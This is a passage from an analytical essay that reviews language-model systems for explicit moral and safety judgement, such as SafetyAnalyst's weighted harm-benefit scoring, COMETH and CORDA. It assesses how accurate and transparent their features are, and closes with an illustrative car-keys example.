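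The explicit model predicted the share of people who would approve with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4 alone. This may be partly because some of the explicit models learned their weights from people's judgements in the same studies.

A second experiment supported the division of labour more clearly. In its stories, one person fishing with a powerful new hook does little damage, but the fish die out if too many people use it. The formula compares what happens if nobody uses the hook with what happens if everyone who wants to use it does. When GPT-4 only estimated these outcomes and the formula gave the verdict, all the predictions of whether people would accept the act were correct, compared with half when GPT-4 worked alone.

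Kwon and colleagues admit that psychologists have no such formula for most moral situations. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) proposes a more general candidate by writing Schein and Gray's theory in the notation of causal models, so that a program can compute with it.

### SafetyAnalyst

The largest system of this kind judges requests to a chatbot instead of stories. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, describe a program that imagines a language model giving a helpful answer to a request and works out what might follow:

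1. It lists the people and groups whom the answer might affect.
2. For each of them, it lists actions that could do harm, such as deception or violence, and actions that could bring benefits.
3. For each action, it lists the effects. Harmful effects fall into 15 kinds, from death to damaged ecosystems, in a classification that draws on Gert's work.
4. It labels each effect as low, medium or high in likelihood, as minor, significant, substantial or major in severity, and as immediate or later.
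5. It multiplies the weights that belong to these labels and adds up the results.

The last step is the explicit rule. Leaving out the discounts for benefits and later effects, the score is

> *H* = Σ *W*(action) × *W*(likelihood) × *W*(severity),

where the sum runs over all the effects and benefits count as negative. If *H* is above zero, the program classifies the request as unsafe. The full rule has 28 weights, of which 16 are for categories of harmful action.

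For the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", the most heavily weighted harm adds 0.21 to the score, and two financial losses add 0.07 each. Several benefits, such as companies using the answer to train their staff, subtract 0.13 each. With all the smaller effects included, the total is −0.05, so the request narrowly counts as safe. A reader can also see that the most heavily weighted harm is, oddly, to the social standing of people at risk of scams rather than to their savings.

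To build the program, Li and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generate 18.5 million features for 18,901 requests. They used these features to train two copies of a much smaller Llama model, one to list harms and one to list benefits. They then fitted the 28 weights to 500 requests already labelled as harmful or harmless.

On public test sets, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 81.2. The best specialised competitor, WildGuard, scored 71.7, and GPT-4 scored 81.6 when simply asked for a verdict. Because of its detailed analysis, SafetyAnalyst took about 6 seconds per request, while WildGuard took 0.2 seconds on the same hardware.

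An operator can change the weights without retraining the language models. A service for vulnerable users could raise the weight of deception, which would push the phishing request and similar borderline requests above zero. Li and colleagues also suggest that a service for businesses could raise the weight of financial loss, but the operator would first have to add that weight, because the existing 28 cover categories of action rather than kinds of effect.

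Readable weights also make strange results easy to see. Fitting to the labels on 500 requests produced weights that hardly anyone would defend as a moral view. Defamation had the highest weight of any action, above harm to children. A benefit counted less than 8% as much as a comparable harm. Significant, substantial and major harms all had the same weight, so an irreversible catastrophe counted no more than a harm people could reverse with effort, if the action, likelihood and timing were the same.

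SafetyAnalyst includes reversibility and duration in its definition of severity rather than recording them separately. A minor harm is "isolated, reversible, temporary, treatable", and a major one is irreversible and persistent. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) combines them in the same way on a seven-point scale. A single scale works when these features vary together, but Maria's missed wedding is irreversible without being a catastrophe, so no level fits it. SafetyAnalyst also doesn't record intention, which matters more for judging Dan than for filtering requests.

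Another problem with adding up effects is that a model can raise the score by listing more people, without finding anything worse. For a typical harmful request, the program lists 15 people or groups, about four harmful actions for each, and between three and four effects for each action, or roughly 210 harmful effects. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the highest severity instead of the sum, because its severity levels only rank harms. Its scale runs from 0 to 5, and telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5. However, a single response mistakenly scored 5 then decides the result.

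### Features made for each kind of act

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) present COMETH, a system that learns the features as well as the weights. It uses 300 stories about six kinds of act, such as stealing and euthanasia. Each of 101 people judged about fifty of the stories, choosing blame, support or neutral.

For each kind of act, COMETH groups stories that received similar judgements. A language model then describes what the stories in a group have in common, using yes-or-no features. The program learns how strongly each feature indicates each group, assigns a story to the best-fitting group, and predicts that group's most common judgement.

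COMETH matched the majority about 60% of the time, while the same language models matched it about 30% when asked directly. That 30% is suspiciously low, since guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, scored from 41% to 64% without COMETH, depending on the wording of the question, so a good prompt might have closed much of the gap.

COMETH's features are also far from domain-general. In the published example, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn at night, and the features include "Rural barn" and "Late at night". Such features could not describe a theft and an injury in the same terms, and a new kind of act needs new features and new human judgements.

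A language model given an explicit rule may not apply it reliably. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten fairly small models on 90 dilemmas, together with ranked rules to follow. The models obeyed prohibitions, such as a rule against killing, more reliably than instructions to minimise total harm. Several failed to keep to a stated order of priority, such as humans before animals. A few lines of ordinary code would apply such an order without error if given correct facts.

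### How accurate are the features?

Li and colleagues asked paid volunteers whether SafetyAnalyst's features were reasonable. The table gives the share of favourable ratings, excluding "unsure" answers.

| Feature | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The effect itself | 54% | 56% |
| Severity or extent | 70% | 60% |
| Likelihood | 73% | 66% |
| Immediacy | 77% | 74% |

If the four judgements were independent, about 21% of the harms would be right on all four (0.54 × 0.70 × 0.73 × 0.77). The real figure is probably higher, because someone who finds a harm implausible may also reject its labels, but it cannot be much above 54%. The volunteers saw the program's answers before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

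Other checks test severity ratings. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* had a language model rate acts on a five-level scale from grave wrongs to very good deeds. Its label matched the median human rating for 18 of the 20 reference acts. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity ratings of 100 counselling dialogues with two experts' verdicts on whether each was harmful. The model agreed with the experts in 78–87% of cases, which the paper calls strong alignment. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33–0.39, where 1 is perfect. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 64–80% agreement. Because the experts gave only yes-or-no verdicts, the comparison also doesn't show whether the model can tell adjacent severity levels apart.

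The best evidence on reversibility comes from Kwon and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's estimates of the cost of reversing damage were close to the true costs, while people often overestimated the costs. The formula is meant to predict people's verdicts, so it did better with people's estimates than with GPT-4's more accurate ones (last two rows of the earlier table). A model of human judgement should therefore use people's estimates, even though GPT-4's would be better for a machine meant to judge impartially.

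Whether a wrong feature changes the verdict depends on the rule. Li and colleagues tested this by shuffling one kind of label at random across all the effects. On one set of requests, shuffling the likelihood labels cut F1 from 88.8 to 76.6, while shuffling the severity labels barely changed it, at 89.1. Severity contributes almost nothing to the verdict on these requests, so errors in it rarely change the verdict. For most of them, an explanation that cites severity would be misleading.

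If one harm is worse than another on all six features, and the language model has an independent 10% chance of getting the order wrong on each, the dominance rule gives the right answer with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Otherwise it almost always returns "incomparable", because it reverses the ranking only if all six features are wrong, a one-in-a-million chance. A weighted sum gives a ranking nearly every time, but one large error on a heavily weighted feature can reverse it.

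### Do the reasons help if their source is opaque?

Because the rule is explicit, the explanation is reliable about which features were used to calculate the verdict. But we still don't know why the language model chose an entry such as "irreversible".

Reading the features directly from inside the model may be unreliable. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that in 14 models, the internal features that seemed to represent morality mostly detected a moral word at the end of the prompt and responded much less to what the story described.

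Readers can still check a stated feature against the story, whatever produced it. In COMETH's published example, the features for the farmer's story include "Armed attacker", although the story as printed doesn't say that the stranger had a weapon. A reader can spot this mistake, but a test of verdicts alone would have missed it, because COMETH still assigned the story to the right group.

A harm that the model left out is much harder to notice. SafetyAnalyst missed the physical harm to babies in a request for a post persuading parents to feed them honey, which can cause a dangerous infection. Jin and colleagues found that InstructGPT's explanations overlooked 39% of the affected parties, such as the people who have to wait longer when someone jumps the queue. An explicit rule cannot weigh a harm that the model leaves out, and its explanation will still look complete.

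A language model may also form an overall impression of Dan and choose features to match it. To detect this, a tester could change only Dan's motive and check whether the model's estimate of how long Maria will be without her keys changes. If spite makes the estimate longer, the program is counting his motive twice, once under intention and once under duration. Asking about duration in a separate prompt that leaves out the motive would prevent this.

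### The car keys story

The following output is an illustration, and no existing system produced it. The language model supplies everything except the comparison and the verdict.

> The first harm is that Maria loses the use of her car. It is mild and short, Dan can undo it, and he intended it, all of which is inferred from "Dan hides her car keys". The second harm is that Maria misses her sister's wedding. The story states this event, but it is inferred that the harm is considerable, that its effects may last years, and that nobody can undo it. The story doesn't state whether Dan knew about the wedding or whether Maria could have got there another way. If Dan had left the keys alone, Maria would probably have suffered neither harm, and no prevented harm was found. The verdict is that Dan acted wrongly, and that he deserves more blame if he knew about the wedding.

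The entries under "Not stated" matter because a language model will usually guess if the program requires an answer. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) similarly argues that tests of moral competence should check whether a model recognises that it needs more information before judging. Here the program could ask the user whether Dan knew, and the rule would then determine how much blame to add.

The riskiest entry is "No prevented harm found". If Maria had drunk a bottle of wine in the story and the model missed it, the output would be the same, and the program would blame Dan for keeping a drunk driver off the road. The program should always ask the model directly what harm the act might have prevented, and print the answer even when it is "none", so that a reader who noticed the wine can object.
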